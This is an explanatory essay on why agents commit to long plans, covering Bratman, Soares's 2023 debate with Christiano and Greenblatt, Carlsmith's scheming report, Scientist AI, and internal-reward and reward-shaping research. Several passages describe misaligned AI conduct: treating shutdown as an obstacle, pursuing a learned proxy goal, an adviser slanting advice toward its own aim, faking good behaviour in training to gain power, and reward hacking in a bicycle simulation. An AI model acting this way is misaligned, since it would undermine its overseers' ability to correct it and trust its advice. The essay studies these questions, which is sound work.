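An agent would gain nothing from committing to a plan if its preferences never changed and it could think through every option instantly and without effort. Each morning it could work out the best thing to do from scratch. If nothing relevant had changed since yesterday, it would arrive at yesterday's plan again, because that plan could only have been the best if its remaining steps were the best way to continue. If something had changed, the agent would switch exactly when switching was better. A commitment would make a difference only on the days when it stopped the agent from doing something better.

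Discounting doesn't undermine this argument if the agent uses a single fixed discount factor. Each day, the weights of all later rewards grow by the same proportion, so the agent's ranking of two distant rewards doesn't change as they get closer. Cariani likewise accepts that a design with a separate filter has no purpose when computing power is effectively unlimited.

The argument applies to solitary tasks. An agent that deals with other people can gain from commitment however well it thinks, because people are more willing to make plans with someone who keeps appointments. Bratman discusses an extreme case invented by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make you ill but won't kill you. You would be paid in the morning, before you have to drink anything, and a machine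 checks whether you could carry out your intention. By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink. You know this at midnight, so you can't form the intention and you don't get the money.

Edward McClennen concludes that a rational person should be resolute and drink the toxin, because a policy of sticking to such plans brings better results. Bratman disagrees. He thinks someone who sees that dropping a plan is better, but keeps it out of loyalty to a good habit, is worshipping the habit. But he suggests that McClennen's view may suit the design of artificial agents, because a designer cares about long-run performance and can build in whatever policy does best overall, even if it sometimes makes the agent do something plainly worse at the time. However, the puzzle depends on a billionaire who pays for intentions, while an agent working alone on a proof or a tunnel gets results only from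 what it does.

Real agents also need time to think. If a full review of the company takes the founder two days, a weekly review uses two-fifths of her working time, and a quarterly one uses about 3 per cent. She will miss some opportunities between quarterly reviews, but Singh assumes that limited agents still do better by reviewing less often, because occasional careful deliberation is often better than frequent poor reasoning. That is plausible for a slow thinker in a complicated world, but it becomes less so as thinking gets faster.

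Fluctuating preferences are a different reason for commitment, and one that remains even if thinking takes little effort. Suppose that on most mornings the founder prefers her company to any alternative, but her preference varies with how she slept and what her rivals announced. If she acts on each morning's preference, one bad enough morning will end the company, however many good mornings she has, because she only has to choose to quit once.

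### What a small chance of quitting does

As an illustration, suppose that a project takes 1,000 days, that an agent has the same small chance p of dropping it each day, and that dropping it destroys all progress. To finish, the agent must get through all 1,000 days without dropping the project, and the probability of that is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. If p is 0.1 per cent, the agent has about a 37 per cent chance of finishing. To have a 90 per cent chance, it needs to reduce p to about 0.01 per cent.

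| Daily chance of dropping the project | Chance of finishing 1,000 days | Chance of finishing 3,650 days | Average days needed to finish a 1,000-day project, restarting after each drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | about 10⁻¹⁴% | 2.3 million |
| 0.1% | 37% | 2.6% | 1,720 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 69% | 1,052 |

An agent that seems very reliable from day to day can therefore be very unlikely to finish a ten-year plan. If the founder has a 0.1 per cent chance of quitting each day, someone who watched her for a month would have only a 3 per cent chance of seeing her quit, yet she would almost certainly quit before the sale.

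A constant daily chance of quitting lowers the value of a final reward just as discounting does. A founder who doesn't discount the future but knows she has a 0.1 per cent chance of quitting each day should value the sale as if her daily discount factor were 0.999. Bratman makes the same point without numbers about writing a book. A writer who knows she won't reconsider at every distraction can more easily justify the early sacrifices.

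The habit of not reconsidering that Bratman describes can also reduce the risk. Suppose the founder can quit only when she reconsiders whether to continue, and has a 0.1 per cent chance of quitting each time. If she reconsiders every ten days instead of every day, she does so only 100 times in 1,000 days, and her chance of finishing rises from 37 to 90 per cent even though her moods are no steadier.

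The result depends heavily on the assumption that dropping the project destroys all progress. At 0.1 per cent a day, the agent drops the project about once every 1,000 days on average. If it picks up where it left off a week later, it loses only about a week in that time. A novelist can often return to an abandoned draft, but a founder who dismisses her staff can't easily get them back. The arithmetic also counts every decision to quit as a mistake, even though quitting early is the best thing a founder can do if her company is bound to fail.

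### Soares's argument from surprises

Nate Soares reaches a conclusion similar to Bratman's, but he starts from the nature of the task rather than the limits of the agent. He wrote *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* in November 2023 in response to people who said that language models had turned out not to want very much, and who asked when those who had predicted goal-driven agents would admit it. Soares replied that the AI systems of the time were also poor at long tasks, such as novel large-scale engineering projects, and that this was more or less the same fact as their not wanting very much.

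He argues that to complete a long task, an agent has to bring about a particular state of the world that would not come about by itself. The world is large and the agent can't see most of it, so things will happen that it did not plan for. Each time, it has to notice the obstacle, understand it, find a way past it and then return to its original target. If it pursues something different whenever it meets an obstacle, it will not reliably reach that target. An agent that reliably succeeds must therefore keep returning to the same target from many different situations, which is wanting in the behaviourist sense.

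Soares considers this almost a tautology. He says an AI that succeeded at such tasks without more of this kind of wanting would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise. He finds support in human evolution, which produced creatures that want good meals and keep finding new ways to get them, even after hunting a prey animal to extinction. He thinks the details of human emotion are probably incidental.

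The abandonment calculation fits his argument if it counts obstacles instead of days. If a project runs into 100 serious obstacles and the agent has a 99 per cent chance of returning to its goal after each one, it has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through them all.

The argument depends heavily on the premise that unexpected obstacles will arise. A time lock that opens a vault after ten years completes a long task, but nobody would say that it wants the vault open, because it cannot deal with obstacles. The premise is hard to deny for a company or a large engineering project.

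However, the tireless agent that replans every morning also wants the sale in this sense, even though it has made no commitment. His argument supports the claim that something in the whole system must keep steering towards one target, but not that this requires a goal stored inside the AI. Some readers replied that people could get the same steadiness by asking a model for the best next action at each step.

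Soares also claims that, although an agent good at long tasks must pursue some target, it need not be the one its developers trained it for or the one its users asked for. He says he has even less argument for this claim. He again uses evolution as an analogy. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but what humans wanted was food, warmth and admiration. In their ancestors' environment, those wants led to plenty of children. Aliens watching early humans might have concluded that they were trying to pass on their genes, but humans later invented birth control.

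An AI could similarly acquire what Soares calls "a tangled web of correlates" of its training goal. Suppose developers train an agent on many short business projects where signing customers always coincides with success. The agent might learn to treat signing customers as a goal in itself. Nobody would notice during training, but when running a company for ten years, it might keep signing customers who lose the company money. Soares also worries that the agent would treat people who discovered the problem and tried to shut it down as one more obstacle to get around.

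This claim doesn't follow from the first. Even if an agent needs a steady target, that target could be exactly the one its developers intended. Whether training produces the wrong target is a separate question.

### Fixed ends and flexible means

An agent can keep its goal and still change how it pursues it, which partly answers the objection that commitment is just stubbornness. In Bratman's example, someone who intends to hit a target and learns that it is somewhere else will normally change where he aims. He still intends to hit the target, and he would miss if he kept his original aim. Singh gives the example of a man committed to being at the airport by six. If he can't get a taxi, he walks to a better place to find one, rents a car or asks a friend for a lift.

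Singh concludes that a rational agent should not be more committed to its means than to its ends. Rao and Georgeff, however, take particular interest in an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. A founder like this could give up on selling the company, but as long as she wanted to sell it, she would stick to her first product until she believed it could not work. This would save her a lot of deliberation. But over ten years the first product is much more likely to need changing than the aim of selling the company, so Singh's rule seems better suited to long plans.

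Leaving plans unfinished also helps. In the panel discussion with Georgeff, Pollack argued that agents must be able to commit to partial plans, because an agent that always made complete plans would rule out too many later options. For example, a founder can commit in her first year to selling the company without deciding who will buy it. Pollack added that, as far as she knew, nobody had yet investigated how an agent should decide when to fill in the details.

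The distinction between ends and means doesn't fully answer the objection, because most ends are also means to something else. The founder may want to sell the company to get rich, and there are other ways to get rich. A company can also turn out to be a bad idea while a sale is still possible, and then changing the product won't help. In *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, Makowski (2016) argues that planners need plasticity as well as stability, mainly for cases where they abandon a plan without reconsidering it.

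Bratman himself holds that "Reasonable stability is not stubbornness." Someone must reconsider if it is obvious to her that doing so would be worthwhile, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgement. That exception matters a great deal for an agent with fluctuating preferences. On a bad morning, it will seem obvious to the founder that she should quit. If she knows that she has such mornings, she has a reason to distrust her judgement on them, and she can wait a few weeks to see whether she still thinks she should quit.

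## The case that goals and rewards can stay outside the system

Some AI researchers think machines could carry out long projects with the goal kept in a prompt and people judging progress. A founder who distrusts her moods could work in a similar way. She writes "sell the company by year ten" in a notebook, and each morning she asks an adviser which action would best serve that goal. The adviser doesn't have to care about the company, or even remember it from one day to the next.

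Much of the argument took place in the comments under Soares's essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* in late 2023. The main critics were Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human preferences, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, defended a view close to Soares's.

### Asking for the next step

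Christiano considers a system that can reliably work out which action would do most to bring about some outcome, X. He thinks it is unclear whether such a system wants X, and proposes testing this by asking it about another outcome, Y. If it works out the best action for Y just as readily, it is good at predicting consequences, and the goal came from the question. If it keeps steering towards X, it wants X in the sense that matters for AI risk.

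He also disputes one of Soares's examples of a long task, a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. A writer can decide what will happen, make a note of it, and then put hints into the earlier volumes. The note connects the books, so nobody has to sustain a desire from the first to the fifth.

In an earlier comment that the forum thread quotes, Soares explains that a written plan isn't enough because reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to plan everything in advance. A complete plan for a biologist's work would need instructions for every way each experiment might turn out. If a laboratory runs one experiment a week for 26 weeks, and each has only two possible results, there are 2²⁶ possible sequences of results, or about 67 million. Planning for all of them is hopeless, so the biologist has to stay involved.

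Greenblatt proposes asking the system again whenever something happens. The laboratory needs 26 answers, each given after the last result is known, and nobody has to write out the branches that don't occur. This also deals with much of Soares's argument from surprises, since each surprise becomes part of the next question.

Repeated asking removes the need for a lasting desire, but the adviser still needs foresight. In week one, it should recommend an expensive microscope only if it can predict that the experiments of week ten will need one. An adviser that looks only one week ahead will give 26 short-sighted answers, even if someone repeats the goal every time. Greenblatt acknowledges that his method might work only with a system that could do the whole long task by itself, and that such a system might be likely to want the outcome, though he thinks this is unclear for reasonable ways of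 training it.

### Rating each hour of work

Greenblatt suggests that people could train a system to give good answers about a six-month project without waiting for the project to end. A person would look at what the system did in one hour and rate it by how much it seems to help the long-term objective. At 40 hours a week, the project would provide about 1,040 hours to rate, compared with one final result. Greenblatt adds that training mainly on long-run results is very expensive even when the long run is two hours.

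The rater plays the same role as Sutton's value function. She forecasts how an unfinished project will turn out, and her forecast serves as the reward for the hour's work. Greenblatt's proposal therefore still requires early signals of progress, but a person provides them.

He thinks a system trained only on the hourly ratings is much less likely to have the long-term outcome as its goal, because it was never rewarded for what happened in month six. Its goal is more likely to be doing whatever the rater will approve of, or some other stand-in for her approval.

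Greenblatt compared this to a company, where an employee may think only about this week's tasks while a manager with longer-term aims keeps redirecting him. Another commenter objected that people throughout a company want things, because employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. Greenblatt agreed but doubted that these wants have to be long-term, and he said their time horizon matters a lot for how dangerous a system is.

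The analogy supports his claim that short-sighted parts can serve a long-term aim. But a company that finishes a ten-year project usually has someone near the top who wants it finished, and in Greenblatt's arrangement the people who set the objective have that role. If they lose interest or can't follow what the system is doing, nobody else is looking after the long-term aim.

### The price of relying on a rater

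A system trained this way can't learn to make better decisions than its raters would endorse, except by luck. Suppose that in year two the startup's AI can spend an hour either polishing the product demonstration or repairing the billing records. The rater believes that polishing raises the chance of selling the company by 0.2 percentage points and that the repairs do nothing. In fact, polishing adds 0.05 points and the repairs add 0.3, because in year ten a buyer's auditors will reject a company with muddled accounts. The AI therefore learns to polish the demonstration. Even if it learned about auditors in pretraining, training on these ratings would make it less likely to act on that knowledge.

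Outcomes that nobody foresees have no effect on the ratings. If an odd experiment in year two leads to the company's best product in year six, no rater in year two will have rewarded it for that. The same is true of harm that shows up late. A system that learned from finished projects could discover both, but there are very few finished ten-year projects to learn from.

Greenblatt accepts that the ratings would depart considerably from the best way of reaching the objective, but he thinks they would depart in ways that make danger less likely. He thinks the loss of performance might be small or large depending on the details. He says someone could consistently believe that systems aiming only at local approval will never achieve long-run results without an immense loss of performance, but he doesn't think anyone has shown this. He didn't offer an experiment against it either. Ordinary employment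 is weak evidence that the loss can be tolerable, since managers review people every few months on projects that won't produce results for years.

### Two meanings of wanting

Kokotajlo replied that all of this still counts as wanting. He thinks wanting is a matter of degree, and that a language model has more of it when someone gives it a suitable prompt and connects it to a program such as AutoGPT, which calls a model repeatedly in pursuit of a goal. He said the system would be "super safe" if people could see and control what it wants, but Soares's title refers only to wanting, not specifically to hidden or uncontrollable wanting.

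Another commenter described the disagreement as a choice about what to count as the system. An observer might find nothing that looks like a worrying desire in the language model alone, but may find that the model and the program that repeatedly prompts it to advance a project together steer steadily towards one outcome.

Christiano agrees that language models already want things if wanting X means proposing good strategies for X when prompted and adapting them to obstacles. In that sense, you can change what a model wants by changing the prompt. But Soares also warns that an AI would treat a shutdown as one more obstacle, and this holds only if the AI keeps its target when people try to change it. Christiano calls it "a sleight of hand" to move from the first meaning of wanting to the second.

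After years of advice on selling her company, the founder asks her AI adviser how to close it with the least harm to her staff. An adviser that takes its goal from her question will tell her, but one that has its own goal of selling the company might exaggerate the costs of closing or suggest waiting another quarter. Both would have given excellent advice about the sale until then, so nobody could have used that advice to tell them apart.

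Chess programs raise a similar problem. One reader in the thread pointed out that a chess program can plan brilliantly towards checkmate but does nothing to stop an opponent who tips over the board. Soares grants that chess programs want things to a slight degree. The reader replied that, if so, we can predict very little about how a system will behave outside the game from the fact that it wants something. However, chess has fixed rules and a small board, so it contains few of the surprises Soares's argument depends on.

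I​t seems to me​ too generous to call the whole dispute verbal.

In the agents of 2023, people had designed the prompts and the surrounding program by hand, and they could read the agent's intermediate goals in its written reasoning. Greenblatt's side found this reassuring, but he said it would no longer hold if developers did a lot of reinforcement learning and most of an agent's ability came from that. Reinforcement learning has since become a standard stage of training, so the reassurance he gave in 2023 doesn't automatically extend to later agents.

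### Goals that belong to someone else

Sutton relies on John McCarthy's definition of intelligence to argue that intelligence needs a goal. Some people who heard the interview answered that the goal need not be the agent's own, since it is easy to imagine an intelligent servant. This is their reading, but it fits McCarthy's writings well. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) defines intelligence by the ability to achieve goals "in the world" and doesn't specify whose goals they are. He describes planning programs that start with general facts, the particular situation and "a statement of a goal", then generate a strategy, usually just a sequence of actions. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) asks what a robot must know about its own mind to carry out the tasks humans will give it. In a set of slides, McCarthy (2004) predicts that we or our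 descendants will have "smart robot servants".

Sutton complains that without a goal there is no better or worse. A goal supplied from outside is enough to answer that complaint, and he nearly accepted this for systems that look for proofs. But he told Patel that an agent that learns on the job also needs feedback while it works. A sentence in a prompt doesn't provide that feedback. Greenblatt's rater could, if her ratings arrive while the system is working and the system changes in response. Anyone who wants to keep the goal outside such an agent therefore has to supply the feedback from outside too.

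### Long projects without long training

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar design by starting from a practical problem. Suppose a developer wants a system that maximises a company's profit over the next year. The direct method is to let the system act for a year, reward it according to the profit, and repeat. Carlsmith points out that there isn't enough time for many year-long attempts.

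Carlsmith suggests that the best way to pursue long-term goals may be with language-model agents. Developers would train the components on other things, then assemble them into an agent that pursues whatever long-term goal the user sets. No training step would depend directly on whether the agent achieved that goal. Carlsmith offers this as a plausible direction and doesn't test it. He also warns that such agents could still behave in some of the ways that worry him about scheming, where an AI fakes good behaviour in training to gain power later.

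Carlsmith considers another option that closely resembles Greenblatt's hourly review. Developers reward short stretches of behaviour according to whether they seem to be leading to the desired long-term result, and they can wait for as much evidence as is practical. Greenblatt expects a system trained this way to care about approval. Carlsmith thinks it might, but it might also come to care about the long-term result itself.

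His analogy is an employee whose supervisor reviews his work. If she can tell whether the work will lead to profit, and he can't fool her, he gets the best reviews by pursuing profit, because he wastes no time thinking about her. If she is a poor judge, he does better to study what impresses her. This weakens the hope that outside ratings will be both safe and effective. Better raters reduce the loss in performance, but they also make it harder to tell from the ratings whether a system wants approval or the result.

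It can also be unclear which result a rating rewards. Carlsmith imagines an assessor who can see that a company is heading for success in three years but can't tell whether it will also do a lot of harm to outsiders. A reward given after three years could take the harm into account. He thinks this ambiguity increases the risk of giving the system a long-term goal that nobody intended.

### Bounded services and a non-agentic scientist

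Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that advanced AI could consist of many services instead of one general agent. Each service would perform a bounded task with limited resources and time. Some services would help develop new ones, so the range of tasks they cover could keep growing until together they do most of what people would want from a general agent.

A startup run this way might use one service to draft a hiring plan and another to check it for mistakes, while the founder decides whether to adopt it. The planning service is done when it delivers the plan, even if the plan covers ten years. Only the founder has the long-term goal of selling the company. She also has to notice when the services' outputs don't fit together, which becomes harder as the services get faster and their plans more complicated.

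*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system called Scientist AI that is meant to have no persistent goals. It would have a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of their uncertainty. Developers would train the system to explain what it observes rather than to imitate or please people. The paper suggests using it to help human scientists and to block actions by other AI systems that it judges too likely to cause harm.

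The founder could ask such a system how likely the sale is if she hires a sales team this year, and how likely it is if she waits. If the answers are 6 per cent and 4 per cent, she has the same kind of information that a value function would give her, but from a system that receives no reward for the sale. This separates the forecast of success from the learner it rewards in Sutton's design.

A short program could still turn the question-answering system into an agent that pursues the sale. It would query the system about every available action, carry out the one most likely to lead to the sale, and repeat. One commenter under Soares's essay expected people to do this quickly with any such system, because a system that does things for you is more useful than one that only explains how to do them. Designs like Drexler's and Bengio's depend on people accepting systems that leave the doing to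 them.

Readers in the same thread also disagreed about whether a system that only answers questions would want anything, though neither side had a way to test this. One argued that a good predictor could provide a design for a fusion power plant and advice on materials and project management, and that training would give it no reason to want anything because it can't influence its training data. Another replied that to design a plant that works, the predictor would have to anticipate obstacles and revise its plans, so it might do much the same thinking as an agent, only in simulation.

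### What the position predicts

If the goal stays outside the agent, changing the instruction should change the target completely. For example, an agent might spend six months making a simulated company grow before a user tells it to wind the company up. It should do this about as well as a fresh copy with the same notes and new instruction. Someone who thinks that long plans require commitment inside the agent would expect it to still favour growth to some extent. On Sutton's account, the agent would have learned to value customers and staff, and those values would mislead it until it had relearned them.

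The position also implies that agents can take on increasingly long tasks without developing preferences that persist between prompts. One commenter in the thread, predicting a version of this, gave a 70 per cent chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that blinded judges would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If so, he was 85 per cent confident that an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. He admitted that he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way his opponents would accept, and another reader answered that defining it was almost the whole disagreement.

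A prediction about the raters would be easier to check. If the raters' judgement limits the plan, replacing them with people who foresee more should improve a project even when the model, its training time and its tools stay the same. The improvement should be largest where the benefits of early work come late and in ways a novice wouldn't expect, as with the startup's billing records.

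## What internal rewards add for a learner of limited foresight

The final result of a ten-year project comes too late to guide an AI system, so a person who rates an hour of its work is rewarding a substitute for that result. A designer can also build a substitute reward into the agent. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) claimed that an agent that can't plan far enough ahead, or is limited in some other way, can achieve more of what its designer wants by pursuing a substitute reward than by pursuing the designer's goal directly. They tested this claim in simulations.

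### One reward for scoring and another for learning

In most reinforcement learning, a single reward both measures how well the agent has done and guides its learning. Sorg and colleagues use two rewards. The designer's reward scores the agent from outside, while the agent tries to obtain the internal reward. Similarly, an investor in the founder's startup might want the company sold in year ten but pay the sales manager a bonus for every contract that a customer renews.

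The optimal reward problem is to find the internal reward that gives the designer the highest score. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, defines the solution in a formula that amounts to this:

R* = the candidate R with the highest E[designer's total reward when the agent pursues R]

E stands for the average over everything that chance might change. The brute-force solution is to give the agent a candidate reward, run it through a simulated lifetime and add up the designer's own reward. The designer repeats this many times for each candidate and keeps the one with the best average. If the designer's own reward is among the candidates, the chosen reward must do at least as well. That follows from the definition, but only experiments can show how much better the chosen reward does, and for which agents.

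### A bird that can't see far enough

In their first experiment, Sorg and colleagues put a simulated bird in a three-by-three grid. The rows are corridors that connect only at their left ends, and a worm lies at the right end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the right end of one of the other two corridors. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten.

The bird can see the worm from anywhere, but it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, set between 0 and 9. The longest trip takes eight steps: six moves, one step to eat and one more before the reward registers. If the bird plans four steps ahead and the reward is eight steps away, every plan it considers is worth zero, so it moves at random.

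The internal reward gives the bird a bonus for taking an action it has not taken recently in the same place. If the bird last took the action there c steps ago, the bonus is proportional to 1 − 1/c, which is 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. With this bonus, the bird moves through the corridors systematically until the worm comes within its planning range.

At a planning depth of 0, the internal reward makes no difference because the bird doesn't plan at all. At a depth of 8 or more, the designer's reward alone produces the best possible behaviour. Between those depths the internal reward helps a great deal, and at some of them it helps at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

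A value function could also have solved this problem. Since the bird can see everything relevant, it could learn how much each position is worth for each location of the worm, and then need to look only one step ahead. Sorg and colleagues didn't test such a bird, so their result shows that a short-sighted planner benefits from some internal signal, but not that it needs the one they tested.

### A bird that can't remember where it has looked

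In the second experiment, the bird can plan any number of steps ahead, but it can see the worm only when they are on the same square. It also has no record of which corridors it has checked since it last ate. Sorg and colleagues ran each agent for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
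| Pursues the designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Pursues the best internal reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded: remembers where it has looked and plans accordingly | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird that pursues the designer's reward does far worse than one that moves at random. Singh and colleagues, who ran the same experiment with shorter lives, explain that the bird's model of the world wrongly predicts food in places where it has found food before. The bird gets stuck acting on that prediction. A new worm never appears where the last one was, so the bird finds no food as long as it keeps returning to the site of its last meal.

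The best internal reward gives a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions not taken recently. The bird's model is still wrong, but the bonus for doing something different is large enough to get it moving again. This bonus must last the bird's whole life, because the bird has to search again after every meal.

With the internal reward, the bird gets about 65 per cent of the way to the unbounded agent's score. The unbounded agent does better because it keeps track of the corridors it has checked. In this case, a good memory helps more than a good internal reward, which supports the case for giving agents notes rather than drives.

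Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unbounded agent needs no separate reward, because it can already get as much of the designer's reward as possible. If they are right, the need for an internal reward depends on the agent's limits rather than on the length of the plan. A ten-year plan would present no special difficulty to an agent that could foresee all ten years. The results of the first experiment are consistent with the conjecture, since the benefit of an internal reward disappears at a depth of 8. But the experiment used a nine-square grid, so it can't show how quickly the benefit would disappear in a world as complicated as a company's.

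### Practising before there is any food

The bird could eat from the start of its life, but a founder has to prepare for years before she earns anything from a sale. Singh and colleagues simulated a situation closer to hers.

The agent lives in a six-by-six grid with two boxes in different corners. When it opens a closed box, it has one step to eat any food inside before the food escapes. An open box has a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. In one version of the experiment, the agent lives for 20,000 steps, and both boxes are empty for the first 10,000. After that, every closed box contains food. The designer scores the agent by how much food it eats.

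The agent learns a value for each action in each situation, with a discount factor of 0.99. At the start of its life, food 10,000 steps away has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Because the agent has never eaten, TD learning also has no food reward to pass back to earlier actions. If the agent gets reward only for eating, it can't learn in the first half of its life that boxes matter.

Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 internal rewards. The best one encourages the agent to open boxes even before they contain food. A hungry agent usually gets −0.05 per step, but it gets −0.01 when a box is half open. It therefore spends the first half of its life learning where the boxes are and how to move between them. This prepares it for when the food arrives, and it eats more over its lifetime than it would with any of the rewards given only for eating.

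The agent still has to learn the route, because the boxes are in different corners in different lives. The reward encodes the fact that opening boxes leads to food, which is true in every life. A startup agent might similarly have a built-in reward for talking to customers but have to learn which ones to talk to.

Too strong a reward for preparation would be harmful. Some of the 54,000 rewards led agents to keep both boxes open even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat. A startup agent rewarded too strongly for talking to customers might likewise never sell the company.

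### The right reward depends on the time available

In another simulation, Sorg made an agent choose between quick and slow rewards. The agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish, worth 1 each. To catch a fish, it has to carry a worm past barriers to the pond without eating it. Worms are like the consulting work that pays right away, and fish are like the product.

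Sorg varied the length of the agent's life from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best internal reward at each length. In lives of about 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent has time to learn to fish but not to benefit much from it, so the best reward strongly favours worms and penalises eating fish, even though the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm. From 26,000 steps, the best reward gives a high value to eating fish and penalises eating worms, so that worms don't distract the agent while it learns to fish.

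With the designer's own reward, fishing, the long-term strategy, becomes the agent's better option only if the agent lives for about 40,000 steps. Sorg made this comparison fairly strong by also searching for the best constant to add to that reward, since a constant changes how much the agent explores at first. With the separate internal reward, fishing becomes worthwhile in lives about a third shorter.

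But the designer has to know how long the agent will live. A reward suited to 20,000 steps would teach the agent to avoid fish, which would be a serious mistake if it lived for 50,000.

### Many lives to find one reward

These searches used far more experience than any single agent gets. Singh and colleagues averaged each reward's results over 200 sampled environments, so testing 54,000 rewards took 10.8 million lifetimes, not counting the different learning rates and exploration rates they tried. If each lifetime meant running a company for ten years, the search would need 108 million years of experience.

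The search also scored agents on the second half of every life, after the food had arrived, so it could detect the benefit of opening boxes. The boxes experiment therefore shows that a suitable internal reward can prepare an agent for a distant benefit, but it doesn't show how to find that reward for a plan that will be carried out only once.

For animals, evolution did the searching. Sorg discusses an example from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, in which people remain afraid of a snake after being told it is harmless. People aren't very good at telling snakes apart, and someone who mistakes a dangerous snake for a harmless one may not survive. A general fear of snakes compensates for this weakness.

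A designer could search for an internal reward in a sufficiently accurate simulator, or reuse one that had worked on other tasks. Sorg and colleagues tested reuse on a small scale. In one of their worlds, the bird can't tell two dark squares apart and wastes time walking in and out of them. The best internal reward there penalises the bird for visiting places where its predictions keep failing. The researchers then gave the same reward to a bird in a different world, where a fan blows it away from the worm. That bird ate 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0335 under the designer's reward and 0.0806 under a reward tuned to the windy world.

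This is encouraging because the rule "avoid what you can't predict" might apply to many tasks. But both worlds are small grids in which the bird does best by walking around one troublesome area. A founder who followed the same rule might avoid the market she needs to enter.

Sorg's thesis also includes an algorithm that improves the internal reward during the agent's life, without a separate search beforehand. It adjusts the internal reward in small steps that seem to increase the designer's reward. In several environments, the resulting agents did better than agents given the designer's reward directly. The algorithm needs some of the designer's reward to arrive along the way. If the only reward comes from a sale in year ten, the algorithm has no information for adjusting the internal reward until then.

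### Rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

If a designer adds rewards for progress, the agent may pursue them at the expense of the goal. Sorg recounts a case in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. The agent rode in circles because they gave it a small bonus for riding in the right direction but no penalty for riding in the wrong one.

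Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The designer gives every situation a number, called its potential and written Φ, that says how desirable the situation is. The bonus for moving from one situation to the next is

F = g·Φ(next) − Φ(now)

where g is the discount factor. Suppose Φ is the number of customers a startup has. Signing its first customer earns a bonus of g·1 − 0 = g. Losing that customer a step later earns g·0 − 1 = −1, which counts as −g because it comes one step later. The two bonuses cancel, so the agent can't profit by going round in circles. Course slides from Brown University (2024) offer this as the intuition behind the theorem: a round trip should earn nothing.

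The general proof uses the same cancellation. Over n steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

gⁿ·Φ(last) − Φ(first)

because the potentials in between cancel, as the value estimates did in the sum of TD errors. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks towards zero, as long as g is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that does end, the designer can set the final potential to zero. What remains is −Φ(first), which is the same whatever the agent does. The bonuses therefore can't change which behaviour is best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward may make the wrong behaviour best, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

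The formula closely resembles the TD error, and the original reward plus the bonus equals it exactly if Φ is the true value of each situation under the best behaviour. This sum averages zero for the best action and less than zero for every other, so an agent that looks only one day ahead could use it to run the whole company. Suppose a sale is worth 100, there is no discounting, and the founder has a 2 per cent chance of selling if she spends today well but only 1.5 per cent if she wastes it. The good day then earns 0 on average, and the wasted day earns −0.5.

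But the founder still needs a good forecast, because setting these potentials requires knowing the chance of a sale in every situation.

Of the internal rewards described earlier, a learned value leaves the best behaviour unchanged because it only predicts the original reward. A reward for progress towards a goal also leaves it unchanged if the agent receives the reward as a change in potential, so that it loses by moving away what it gained by moving closer. Rewarding the agent for every step it spends near the goal can change the best behaviour, since the agent may prefer to stay near the goal and never reach it. Built-in rewards, such as the bird's taste for novelty, usually change it too.

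### When an agent needs the wrong reward

The theorem concerns the best possible behaviour, which a limited agent may never reach. Singh and colleagues argue that this makes safe bonuses less useful for such agents. They cite a proof by Wiewiora that, for agents like the one in the boxes experiment, adding a potential-based bonus is equivalent to starting with different value estimates, which experience gradually overwrites. A safe bonus for opening boxes would help in the second half of the agent's life only if its effect lasted through the 10,000 steps without food.

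The forgetful bird has a different problem. Its faulty model makes going back to where it last ate look like the best plan. The bird needs a reward that permanently changes what it tries to do, because a bonus that preserved this plan would not help.

For an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead, a safe bonus does have a lasting effect. The bonuses along a short plan add up to the potential at its end minus a constant. This has the same effect as the critic in LeCun's design, which estimates the future cost after the last step the agent's model predicts. Sorg compared such evaluations with freely chosen internal rewards in several environments, including the board game Othello. He found that the freely chosen rewards gave better results and concluded that the best reward for a limited agent is sometimes outside the safe class.

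A designer therefore has to choose between a guarantee and a possible gain in performance. The guarantee matters most for an agent with enough time and ability to exploit a badly designed bonus. A weak or short-lived agent may make no progress without a bonus, even one that is wrong in theory. A designer who improves such an agent would have to recheck the bonus, because the agent may learn to exploit it.

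### Curiosity as an internal reward

In the late 2010s, researchers put a lot of effort into internal rewards that require no knowledge of the task. Some rewarded an agent for reaching situations it had rarely visited, and others for seeing things it had failed to predict. A standard test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player may explore for a long time before scoring any points. An agent that presses buttons at random rarely scores, so it has little reward to learn from.

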